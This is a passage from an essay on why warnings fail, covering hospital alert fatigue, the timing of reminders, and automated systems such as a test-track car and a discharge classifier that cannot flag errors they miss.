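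If readers lack the staff, time or authority to act on a warning, rewriting it won't solve the problem. Sending an alert to the right person is an obvious improvement, but there is little evidence on how much it changes outcomes. More elaborate remedies also need better testing. According to the 2026 review that described the nurses' alerts, studies of tiered alerts, compulsory explanations for dismissals and software that learns which alerts to suppress were done at single sites and showed only that these remedies were feasible.

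For people who forget, the timing of a warning may matter more than its wording. The message beside the strange apartments worked while people were estimating the price. Advance notice may also make a later prompt more effective. Purmehdi found a correlation of 0.49 between label effectiveness and earlier publicity about the same danger, though this rests on few studies. The doctors could learn the rule about medicines in training and then see the question "Has this patient stopped taking prescribed medicines?" on the discharge form.

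It is harder to prompt people about an error when the system cannot detect it. The car on the test track could not warn drivers about an object it had not recognised, and general reminders to watch the road did not make them expect to brake. Victor and colleagues recommend designing the car either to work without relying on the driver or to require the driver to share control throughout. A hospital equivalent would be to have someone ask every patient about their medicines and to lock the discharge papers until the answer is on the form. Staff would then find the cases that the rule covers without having to suspect that the classifier was wrong.
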